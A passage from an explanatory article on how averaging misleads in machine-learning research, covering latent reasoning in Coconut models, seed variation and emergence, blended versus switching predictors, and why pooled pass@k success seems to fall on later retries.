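Rizvi-Martel and colleagues took GPT-2 and three newer small models, all already trained on ordinary text, and used Coconut to fine-tune them on ProsQA. They then removed all the latent steps and checked which of the two possible answers each model gave a higher probability. They ran a similar test on small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles.

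| Model | Accuracy with latent steps | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Two layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Two layers, from scratch, mean of three other runs | 96.0% | 30.9% |

These are also averages, and two equal averages can come from different sets of correct answers. GPT-2 got 3 of 300 puzzles wrong in each condition, so removing the latent steps can have changed the outcome on at most six. At 75% accuracy in each condition, it could have changed the outcome on up to half of the puzzles.

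A few puzzles do seem to depend on the latent steps. In a separate set of 500, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found 17 that the fine-tuned model answered correctly only when it used the latent steps. On most puzzles, the final answer dominated the model's state before the latent steps began. In the model that wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate category dominated in turn and the answer came last. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuned Coconut model works out the answer while processing the question and then copies it through the latent steps.

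This undermines the claim that the continuous thoughts perform a breadth-first search, at least in these models. But it doesn't show that the models consider one path at a time, because GPT-2 has 12 layers and could compare many paths in parallel while it reads the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate reasoning that a model has absorbed into its layers.

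The models trained from scratch clearly need their latent steps, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so a model that scores 13.8% isn't just guessing. This is probably because training taught the model to name the first category on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. Without latent steps, the model may name an early category when the question asks for the last.

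The 13.8% also comes from an unusually low run. None of the three other runs can have scored below about 19%, given their mean and spread. With four layers and no latent steps, the three runs averaged 33.2%, but one of them scored 61.8%, so the other two must have averaged about 19% and the mean describes none of the three. Latent steps mattered less in the deeper models. Eight-layer models averaged 83.4% accuracy with them and 67.9% without.

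Needing latent steps also doesn't show that a model uses them to follow several paths, because a model that follows one path needs them to keep track of its position. The evidence for superposition in these models comes from probes. At intermediate steps, the probability was divided mainly between the correct next category and its wrong neighbours. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues averaged these shares over puzzles, so a model that committed to one category in every puzzle, and sometimes chose the wrong one, could produce the same averages.

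They calculated entropy for each puzzle before averaging, so their measurements show how spread out the probability was within single puzzles. In the two-layer model, entropy was higher at the latent steps than at the corresponding steps of written reasoning. The effect of vector size is also consistent with superposition. Holding many candidates at once should take a large vector, and two-layer models with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer never got above 65%, while those with 768 numbers reached about 96%. For models of this kind, the case for superposition is reasonable, though less direct than the case against it in Soft Thinking.

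These experiments don't cover every way of training a model to reason in vectors. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines both Coconut and CODI, which trains a model's hidden states to match those of a model that writes its steps out. Training a model to imitate one written solution may make it even less likely to keep track of alternatives.

A sharper test would change part of a latent step. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) assumes that if latent tokens carry the reasoning, targeted changes to them should affect the answer. To count paths, a researcher could weaken only the part of a vector that represents path A, see whether the model becomes less likely to continue along A, then restore it and do the same for B. Both changes should have an effect if the model holds both paths at that step, but if it alternates between them, only the change to the path it is currently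 following should have one.

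## Training runs: skills learned in turn or together

In one of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' experiments, the mean accuracy of three training runs was not representative of any of them. Averaging runs can also make a network that learns its skills one after another appear to learn them at the same time. This can happen when the runs differ only in their random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and often the order of its training data.

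### Two skills, one unit of time apart

Suppose a researcher trains many copies of a network. In every run, skill A appears suddenly and skill B appears just as suddenly one unit of time later, so neither skill is ever partly learned. The times at which A appears are spread evenly between 0 and 10 across runs. At time 5, half of the runs have A, and the 40% that acquired A by time 4 also have B. The pooled scores are therefore 50% for A and 40% for B, and both have risen by 10 points per unit of time since time 1. From these averages alone, the network would seem to have about half learned both skills, and to be learning them gradually and together.

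The table compares the joint results at time 5 with those of runs that have the same average scores but learn the two skills independently.

| Skills at time 5 | B always follows A | Independent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 20% |
| Only A | 10% | 30% |
| Only B | 0% | 20% |
| Neither | 50% | 30% |

The covariance is 0.40 − 0.20 = +0.20. It is positive because some runs are further along than others, which has the same effect as shared difficulty in the two-question example. The empty "only B" row is more informative because it shows that B never comes first. It does not show that B depends on A, since B might just need more practice. The row also can't show how suddenly either skill appeared. To see that, the researcher has to plot each run separately or align the runs at the moment A appeared, as Smith and Ell did with people.

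Even a single run can mislead if the researcher tests it too rarely. With a test every two units of time, A and B would appear at the same test in half of the runs. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) raises this possibility about BERT, an early language model. The standard version seemed to improve suddenly at using short and long stretches of context together, while a modified version improved at one length after another. But the standard version improved later in training, when the researchers saved copies of the model less often, which may be why the improvement looked simultaneous.

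### Children and GPT-2

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) made an early attempt to settle the question for a language model in *Language acquisition*. They called learning sequential if a complex skill does not start to improve until simpler ones are mastered, and parallel if all skills improve at the same time but at different speeds. They pointed out that the times at which skills reach a pass mark can be the same under either scheme. The order in which skills pass therefore can't distinguish the schemes, so researchers need to know when each skill begins to improve.

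Evanson and colleagues trained 48 copies of GPT-2 with different seeds and gave each copy 96 language tests every 100 steps. Each test consisted of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. On 64 of the tests, all the models ended above 50%, the score expected from guessing. Scores on 95% of those 64 tests had started to improve within the first 300 steps, so the researchers concluded that the models learned the skills in parallel.

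The curves for single tests were noisy, so Evanson and colleagues plotted averages for three groups of tests, which the models had acquired early, midway or late. A group's average can rise from the start even if only a few of its tests do. The 95% figure avoids this problem because it counts tests one by one. But they do not say whether they averaged the 48 runs before counting, so the figure may still pool the runs. In the example above, skill B's average over 48 runs would start to rise at about time 1.2, when the earliest run acquires it, although a typical run acquires it at time 6.

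A positive slope is also an easy criterion to meet. Evanson and colleagues do not make clear whether accuracy had to rise over the whole 300 steps or only at some point during them. A score that fluctuated at random would meet the first criterion half the time. It would meet the second 96% of the time, because 23 of the 24 possible orders of four measurements include at least one rise. The late group's average fell at first, which they attribute to an early bias towards plural verbs.

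Evanson and colleagues analysed the order of learning separately for each run, so pooling is less likely to have distorted the result. They ranked the tests by how long the model took to reach 90% of its final accuracy, and the rankings from pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.74. But this measure makes tests that a model barely learns look easy. If a model ends at 55% on a test, it counts as having acquired the skill at 49.5%, which is no better than guessing. They acknowledge the problem, and found that a test of simple sentences was, oddly, among the last to be acquired. If final scores were similar from run to run, they could explain some of the correlation between the rankings.

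The comparison with children used speech samples from 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 to 71 months. A child counted as having learned a construction if it occurred in the child's sample. Only simple sentences, questions and relative clauses had a matching test for the models. Of the 48 models, 46 learned these three in the children's order, when about eight would have done so by chance. This is evidence of a shared order for the three constructions. But speech samples, like the table for time 5, can show only which construction comes first, not whether children also learn in parallel, starting on the next construction before mastering the previous one.

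Splitting the tests further, by whether the nouns in a sentence matched in number, changed what the models seemed to have learned. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model can choose the right verb by matching it to the nearest noun. If the nouns differ in number, this shortcut gives the wrong answer. On such sentences, the models never got above chance for relative clauses and barely reached it for questions. Pooling the two types of sentence had hidden this. A model that got 90% of the matching sentences right and 30% of the others would score 60% overall and appear to have learned some grammar.

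One shortcut can also raise scores on many tests at once, so some of the early improvement in the 64 rising curves may have come from a single shortcut rather than from 64 skills learned in parallel. The models were small and learned from only 181 megabytes of text. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text scored above 75% on the mismatched sentences.

### A smooth loss made of separate steps

Researchers usually follow training through the loss, which is high when a model gives the correct next token a low probability. The average loss over a large body of text falls smoothly, following a power law. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on each token of a separate set of texts. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short period and then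 levelled off. Tokens differed mainly in when the drop came.

The average can be smooth because these drops are spread out over training. Let *p*(*τ*) be the share of tokens whose drop is centred on time *τ*, and let *g* be the shape of a typical drop. The rate at which the average loss falls at time *t* is then approximately

∫ *p*(*τ*) *g*(*t* − *τ*) d*τ*.

This is a version of the mixture identity in which tokens are grouped by learning time. If each drop is short, how fast the average loss falls depends on how many tokens the model is learning at that moment. For example, if the number of tokens being learned at time *τ* shrinks as 1/*τ*², the loss still to be removed at time *t* shrinks as 1/*t*, which is a power law even though no single token's loss follows one. Wang and colleagues found that the measured learning times, combined with one typical drop, closely reproduced the fall in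 the average loss.

The drops for a given token came at similar times in three runs with different seeds, so the smoothness comes mainly from differences between tokens within a run. In the example of skills A and B, it came from differences between runs. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) had already tracked a million tokens across five runs, and argued that models acquire some capabilities only after others.

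Wang and colleagues built part of the stepwise pattern into their analysis. They fitted an S-shaped curve to every token's loss. Such a curve always has a centre, so even a token learned in two stages would get a single learning time. They describe the curve as a simple way to find the main drop and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

An intervention gives better evidence that the learning times are meaningful. In a smaller model, the researchers estimated which training texts had many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then trained on those texts more often from step 2,000. The loss on separate texts fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

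A single token's loss may combine several skills. To get the tens digit of 248 + 137, a model has to add the tens and carry a one from the units. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small network on such sums. When they grouped digits with similar loss curves, the groups roughly matched the digits' positions, but no group separated sums with a carry from those without. At most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry.

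Kangaslahti and colleagues then split each loss curve further. Training moves a network's weights in many directions at once, and they used calculus to estimate how much the movement in each direction changed the loss on a given digit. When they grouped digits by these partial curves, one group was 97% carries. The loss curves for individual digits had not revealed this skill because they averaged over directions. Similarly, testing children individually had not revealed Siegler's mixture of strategies.

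The evidence that this skill arrived in a sudden breakthrough is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve speeds up most, but even a gently sloping curve has such a moment. Their method also forms a separate set of groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to find one very pure group. They tested it only on small models, the larger with 40 million parameters.

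### Hundreds of seeds

Models may learn a given token at a similar time in every run, but some skills vary greatly from seed to seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this variation because of a dispute about emergence, the sudden improvement of some skills as models get larger. Researchers who plot a skill against model size usually train one model per size, or average the results of a few.

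Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to count from one number to another and to add long numbers, using 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition. They trained the networks on sequences of up to 30 numbers and sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on sequences of 60 numbers and sums of 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could solve the longer problems and one that mostly failed, although only the seed differed.

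When runs fall into two groups, the mean differs from the mode (the most common score). In this simplified example, a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores zero.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

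Successful models are equally good at every size, and even the smallest size sometimes succeeds. Only the probability of success changes with size. The mean rises steadily, which wrongly suggests that larger models are gradually getting better at the task. The mode jumps from 0% to 90% between sizes 3 and 4, which wrongly suggests that the task suddenly becomes learnable there. A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see a jump somewhere, and may see the score fall again at the next size.

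Zhao and colleagues found this contrast in their addition results. The mode jumped, while the mean changed more gradually. The share of runs scoring above 20%, and the average score of those runs, also rose gradually, except for a jump between two and three layers. Some minimum size seems necessary, since no one-layer network learned to count beyond its training length. But a few runs succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did.

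Zhao and colleagues also show two seeds for the counting task, one with a sudden jump as network size increases and the other with a nearly straight line. These were the most extreme of the 250 seeds, so they are examples of what can happen, and are not typical. They note that using the same seed for networks of different sizes does not give them related starting weights. Each point on a line is therefore a separate draw, not a stage in the growth of one network.

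In one set of counting experiments, the mean fell and then rose again as the networks got wider. The average score of successful runs, those above 50%, kept rising, so the dip came from a lower probability of success. However, averaging only the successful runs can itself create a rise, because a run that slips from 55% to 45% is no longer counted, which raises the average. This effect matters little if successful and failed runs have very different scores, but it matters more if many runs score near the cut-off.

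### Two peaks in language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues partially restarted two small Qwen2.5 models instead. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the models further on mixes of news and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. They report 80 restarts for each mix, though an appendix gives 20 for the mixes used with the larger model.

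When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one group still scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. The two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the format, so the gap between their scores is much weaker evidence of a difference in knowledge.

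A histogram can show two peaks by chance, so Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test. The test takes the curve showing the share of runs at or below each score, finds the single-peaked distribution whose curve comes closest, and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. This gap, called the dip, is small when one peak fits well and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the runs have one score and the other half another. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU data, if the scores came from a single-peaked distribution, a dip at least as large as the observed one would occur less than once in a thousand times.

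The test doesn't show why there are two peaks. If training in the example of skills A and B stopped at time 5, half the runs would have skill A and half would not, although all would have it by time 10. Zhao and colleagues trained the counting and addition networks until they had mastered the training problems, which makes early stopping a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. But the smaller Qwen model made only two passes through its data, so its failed copies might just have been slow. All copies of a model also shared most of their starting weights, so they may vary less than models trained entirely from scratch.

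An experiment by Zhao and colleagues on forming questions gives clearer evidence about strategy. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a network has to move the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit every question example used in training. On test sentences where the two rules produce different questions, the grammatical rule scores 100% and the simpler rule scores 0%.

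With one training mix, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, so different seeds had led to different rules. Three-layer networks trained on the same mix clustered around 70%. Ten of these inconsistent networks would have the same average as seven networks that used the grammatical rule and three that used the simpler one. Individual scores do reveal a strategy here, because the researchers designed the test so that each rule would produce a different score.

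### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

Schaeffer and colleagues, as Zhao and colleagues summarise them, argue instead that many sudden gains are artefacts of all-or-nothing marking. Suppose a model has to get all 40 digits of a sum right, with an independent chance of error on each. At 90% accuracy per digit it gets only 1.5% of sums right, at 95% it gets 13%, and at 99% it gets 67%. A steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden ability to add. On this view, researchers should use a continuous measure such as the loss, which should make the jump disappear.

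Zhao and colleagues tested this by taking the model's loss on the worst digit of each sum and averaging over sums. The addition runs still formed two groups. Runs also formed groups when measured by loss on MMLU and on the question-forming task, and the dip test was significant for both. At some settings, the loss revealed groups among weak models that accuracy had hidden because all of those models scored near zero. But the distribution of loss on the training data had a single peak across 80 seeds, so variation in general language modelling could not by itself explain the split.

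A continuous measure can still mislead. The chance of getting all 40 digits right is a continuous function of the accuracy per digit, but it is so steep that it can stretch one broad group of runs into two peaks. Loss on the worst digit may be steep as well. A change of scale can narrow a wide gap between runs but can't fill it. The networks at 0% and 100% on the question-forming task are therefore better evidence of a real split than two overlapping peaks would be.

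The two explanations are compatible. All-or-nothing marking can exaggerate an improvement that each model makes gradually, and differences between seeds can produce a jump when only one model of each size is trained. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still had them under continuous measures. It is unknown whether seeds explain those jumps, because Zhao and colleagues used small networks and partly retrained models. A curve with one training run per size can't show whether seeds caused a jump, whichever metric it uses.

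### Blending two predictors or switching between them

The three-layer networks that scored around 70% could have been inconsistent because they weighed both rules on every sentence, or because they applied one rule to some sentences and the other to the rest. The same uncertainty affects a theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes this ability as a weighted blend of two strategies.

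In one of their three settings, small networks predict the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. Each urn holds eight types of ball in its own proportions, and the networks train on draws from a fixed set of urns. A memorising predictor, *M*, assumes that the balls come from one of the training urns and infers which one from the draws so far. A generalising predictor, *G*, assumes that any proportions are possible and uses the count of each type drawn so far, plus one. If three of the first 12 balls are red, *G* gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(12 + 8), or 20%.

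Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's prediction as

*h* = *wM* + (1 − *w*)*G*, with *w* = 1/(1 + e^(−*η*)) and *η* = *γN*^(1−*α*)Δ*L* − *C*.

Here *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and *C* is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants *γ* and *α*, and a third constant inside *C*, come from fitting the formula to networks' predictions. Early in training the penalty dominates, so *w* is small and the network generalises. As *N* grows, the lower loss outweighs the penalty and the network shifts towards memorising. With more training urns, the memorising predictor is more complex, so the shift comes later.

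The networks behaved this way in all three settings, and the formula predicted their outputs well, with an average *R*² of 0.97 in a setting based on linear regression. In this sense the networks adopt the two strategies in turn. But in between, *w* is well away from both 0 and 1, and the formula implies that the network blends the strategies within every prediction.

A network that switched from one prompt to the next could produce the same averages. Suppose that on every prompt *M* gives red a probability of 0.9 and *G* gives it 0.5, and that *w* is 0.5.

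| Network | Half of the prompts | Other half | Average prediction | Average distance from *M* | Average distance from *G* | Mean squared error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blends | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Switches | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how close each network was to the two predictors on a scale from 0 for *G* to 1 for *M*. Both networks in the table would score 0.5, so the correlations of 0.98 or more that they report between this measure and *w* can't distinguish blending from switching.

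The fit to the networks' predictions may be more informative, because the formula gives the wrong answer on every prompt if the network switches. But the overall fit may still be high even if the network does switch. Wurgaft and colleagues found that one predictor or the other dominated except at intermediate amounts of training and numbers of tasks. Suppose only a tenth of the predictions come from that middle region, where the network switches as in the table, and the formula is exact everywhere else. The mean squared error is then 0.004. If the predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is about 0.083, so *R*² is still 0.95.

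A direct test would calculate the weight for each prompt, as (*h* − *G*)/(*M* − *G*), using only prompts on which the two predictors clearly disagree. In the middle region, a blending network should give weights clustered around one intermediate value, while a switching network should give one cluster near 0 and another near 1. The dip test could then distinguish one cluster from two. Following the same prompts through training would also show whether each prompt's weight shifts gradually. The average weight would rise smoothly even if each prompt flipped from *G* to *M* at a different time, just as the averages for skills A and B did.

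Even a steady weight of 0.5 on every prompt would not prove that the network runs both predictors in parallel, because a single procedure could give answers that lie between theirs. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain how a network weighs the two solutions internally. To find out, researchers would have to disable the parts of the network that support one predictor and see whether the answers move to the other's, as with latent steps.

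## Repeated attempts: why later tries seem to do worse

Evaluators often run one trained model several times on the same problem, starting from the beginning each time, and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. When evaluators average pass@k over many problems, later attempts seem to do worse, even if the model's chance of solving each problem never changes.

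### Two problems, ten attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a test has two problems, one with *p* = 0.5 and the other with *p* = 0.01. The average success rate on one attempt is 25.5%. Within ten attempts, the model solves the first problem 99.9% of the time and the second 9.6% of the time, which averages 54.7%. Assuming *p* = 0.255 for both problems would give a prediction of 1 − 0.745¹⁰, or 94.7%. This is too high because, as with Estes's exponential learning curves, averaging the curves for different problems doesn't give the same curve as using their average *p*.

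The pooled success rate also drops after a failure. Suppose the model makes 100 first attempts at each problem. On average, 50 fail on the easy problem and 99 on the hard one. If the model retries all 149, about 25 retries will succeed on the easy problem and one on the hard one, for a success rate of 17.4%. The table continues the calculation for attempts that follow only failures.

| Attempt | Share of these attempts on the hard problem | Pooled chance of success |
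|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 66% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 80% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 89% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 94% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 1.1% |

Attempts that follow failures are more often attempts at the hard problem, much as errors in the word-learning experiments collected on hard words. Each attempt is made without information about the others, so an evaluator would be wrong to conclude from the last column that the model repeats its mistakes or that earlier failures harm its later attempts.

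### A drop without any memory

Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RetryRoute*, give a general formula for this drop. If *p̄* is the average success rate and Var(*p*) is the variance of *p* across problems, the pooled success rate after one failure is

*p̄* − Var(*p*)/(1 − *p̄*).

In the example, this is 0.255 − 0.060/0.745 = 0.174. A variance can't be negative, so the pooled rate never rises after a failure, and it falls whenever problems differ in difficulty.

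Cui and colleagues studied six open models that edit images on instruction, using other models to judge the results. One model passed 67% of edits on the first try, but when it retried the edits it had just failed, it passed only 15%. By the formula, a drop that large means *p* has a standard deviation of about 0.41 across edits. The maximum for that average is 0.47, which occurs if the model always passes some edits and never passes the rest. So most edits must have been either very easy or nearly impossible for this model.

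Each retry was a fresh run with a new random seed and no access to the rejected edit, although the researchers' term for these cases, "sticky failures", could suggest that the model gets stuck. In one set of tests, a second model's pass rate was 73.3% overall and 43.6% on edits that the first model had failed. The first model's failures cannot have harmed the second, so this drop must come from selection. The first model's retries passed only 14.3% of the time, so much of the difficulty was specific to that model.

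Selection also makes the judges' passes less reliable on later tries. A second judge confirmed 84–93% of passes on first tries but only 51–75% of passes that came after a failure. Genuine successes are rarer among edits that have already failed, so mistaken passes make up a larger share of all passes. A high pass@k may therefore partly reflect how many chances a judge had to pass an edit by mistake.

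### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

With many problems of varying difficulty, the average can follow a curve that has a different form from the curve for any single problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained a pattern that Brown and colleagues had found the year before. Brown's team had run Pythia models, a family of open language models, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, with 10,000 independent attempts per problem. The average success rate closely followed

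−ln(average pass@k) ≈ *ak*^(−*b*).

When the success rate is high, the left side nearly equals the average failure rate, so the failure rate falls as a power law. The fitted *b* ranged from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. For the largest, the fitted curve gives success rates of 1.6% on one attempt, 47% within 100 and 87% within 10,000. If every problem had *p* = 0.016, the model would reach about 80% within 100 attempts and practically 100% within 1,000.

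On any single problem, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the problems separately and found this shape, but their method of estimation almost guarantees it. If *c* of *n* attempts at a problem succeeded, they estimated pass@k as the share of all possible sets of *k* of those attempts that include at least one success. For a given *k*, this estimate depends only on *c* and *n*, not on the order of the successes, and it is close to 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k* while *k* is much smaller than *n*. The better reason to expect exponential curves is that Brown's team drew the attempts independently.

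The average follows a power law if there are enough very hard problems. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of problems with success rate *p*. The condition is that, as *p* approaches zero,

*f*(*p*) ≈ *Cp*^(*b*−1),

where *C* and *b* are positive constants. In words, the share of problems with a success rate below some small threshold must be proportional to that threshold raised to the power *b*. If *b* is 0.37, a threshold ten times lower reduces the share by a factor of only 2.3. After *k* attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, so their share shrinks roughly as *k*^(−*b*).

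*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to e^(−*kp*), so the average failure rate for large *k* is approximately

∫ e^(−*kp*) *Cp*^(*b*−1) d*p* = *Ck*^(−*b*) ∫ e^(−*z*) *z*^(*b*−1) d*z*,

where *z* = *kp*. The integral on the right is a constant, written Γ(*b*), so the failure rate is *C*Γ(*b*)*k*^(−*b*). For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *b* = 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(*k* + 1). The pooled chance of success is 50% on the first attempt, 33% after one failure and 25% after two.

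*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a power law by assuming a family of difficulty distributions. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the condition near zero is sufficient for a power law whatever the distribution, and necessary under mild assumptions. If very hard problems are rare enough, the failure rate falls faster than any power of *k*, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also shows.

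The theorem describes a continuous spread of difficulty, but a real test has a finite number of problems. In the two-problem example, the average failure rate soon becomes almost exactly half of 0.99^*k*, an ordinary exponential. The average over 128 problems must also become exponential eventually, or level off if the model can never solve some of them. The power law can therefore hold only over a limited range of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it appears partly because benchmark designers include problems of widely varying difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in results that follow a power law.

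### Predicting the curve from fewer attempts

The exponent *b* shows how much further attempts will help, but it depends on the problems that are hardest to measure. After 1,000 attempts, a problem with *p* = 0.0001 will probably have no successes, so it looks the same as an impossible one. The standard method estimates average pass@k at several values of *k*, then fits a straight line on logarithmic scales. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution of *p* to the counts of successes. They can't measure *p* for a problem the model never solved, but they can count such problems, and the fitted distribution has to account for that count. The shape of the distribution near *p* = 0 gives *b*.

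With all the Pythia data, the two methods gave similar exponents. In simulations where the true exponent was known, the new method's relative error was about ten times smaller. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation to reach the same accuracy. The estimate still depends on an assumed shape for the unobservable part of the distribution, although the researchers report that the method works well even when the assumed distribution is wrong.

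*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a way to choose which problems to attempt more often. It shows that, for a simple estimator, the best number of attempts at a problem is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)^(2*k*−1)). To estimate pass@10 in the two-problem example, an evaluator should give the hard problem about 93 times as many attempts as the easy one. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the hard problem, because the model is nearly certain to solve the easy one within ten attempts.

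### When a model can see its earlier attempts

So far, no attempt has had access to an earlier one. But many systems show a model its previous answer and ask it to try again, so the earlier attempt could itself help or harm the later one. Measuring this effect requires comparing these retries with fresh retries on the same failed problems. In the two-problem example, fresh retries succeed 17.4% of the time. If retries that could see the failed attempt succeeded 12% of the time, seeing it would have lowered the success rate by 5.4 percentage points, not the 13.5 points found by comparing them with first attempts. If they succeeded 20% of the time, seeing it would have raised the rate by 2.6 points, even though 20% is below the first-attempt rate of 25.5%.

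The difference between these baselines can be large. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a model that repairs software bugs succeeded on 268 of 449 first attempts, or 60%. A plain retry fixed only 29.8% of the 181 failures, so retries that could draw on a record of the failure should be judged against 29.8%. Measured that way, the study could not tell a modest gain from none. Some studies lack this baseline. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) acknowledges that all its retries included the error message, so it can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of trying again.

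*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) directly compares parallel and sequential attempts. Parallel attempts here are independent runs, not parallel paths within one run. In sequential attempts, the model sees either its last answer or all its previous answers before it tries again. The study tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on the 30 questions of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and on 167 programming problems.

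Independent attempts generally did better than sequential ones for the same number of answers. The researchers used the same questions for both methods, so a harder set of questions for one method cannot explain the gap. But the first comparison was uneven, because they combined the independent answers (by majority vote in mathematics and by tests in programming) while taking only the last answer from each sequence. When they combined the answers for both methods, the gap narrowed in programming but remained. It also remained in mathematics when they assumed a perfect checker that would pick out any correct answer, which is equivalent to comparing pass@k.

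The length of the prompt did not explain the decline either. When Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the programming problems, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed (62.2% without the code and 63.2% with the most). The earlier answers themselves seemed to matter more. When the prompt included them, models spent less time reasoning and their new answers were more alike. The average cosine similarity between embeddings of Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs was 0.877 for independent attempts and 0.963 when the prompt included its previous program.

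Another of their experiments shows why the success rate of single attempts can be misleading. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its earlier solutions and drew several independent attempts from that same starting point. A single attempt could do better with the earlier solutions than without them, but with more attempts, starting from scratch did better. Suppose that fresh attempts have a 50% chance on each of ten questions, while attempts given earlier solutions always solve six of the questions and never solve the other four. A single attempt with earlier solutions has the higher success rate, at 60%, but further attempts solve no additional questions. Fresh attempts solve an average of 75% of the questions within two tries and 94% within four.

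When Gu and colleagues showed models earlier attempts along with the errors from every test, including tests normally hidden from the model, two of the three models whose results they show no longer did worse than with independent attempts. A model would rarely have this feedback in practice.

### Showing or hiding the same failure

Each model produces its own history over repeated attempts, so the failed answers differ from one sequence to another. A more controlled experiment starts from the same failed answers and varies only what the model is shown next.

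Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, did this with small programming models on 378 tasks. When a program failed, the model received either the original task alone (a fresh retry) or the task and its failed program. After up to eight retries, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had solved 74.9% of all tasks with fresh retries and 68.8% when it saw its failures. At 3 billion parameters the figures were 77.8% and 70.9%, and at 7 billion the difference was not statistically significant. Models that saw a failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh retries. Adding the test results to the failed program made no detectable difference. But the smallest model solved 12.2 points more when it retried with those results than when it did not retry at all, so without fresh retries for comparison, the feedback would have appeared to help a lot.

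Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran a similar experiment on hard math problems, with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. For each problem, they kept one failed proof constant and varied the prompt. Each model made four independent attempts per prompt. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once.

| What the model saw besides the problem and an instruction to prove it | Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
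|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |
| Notice, its own failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |

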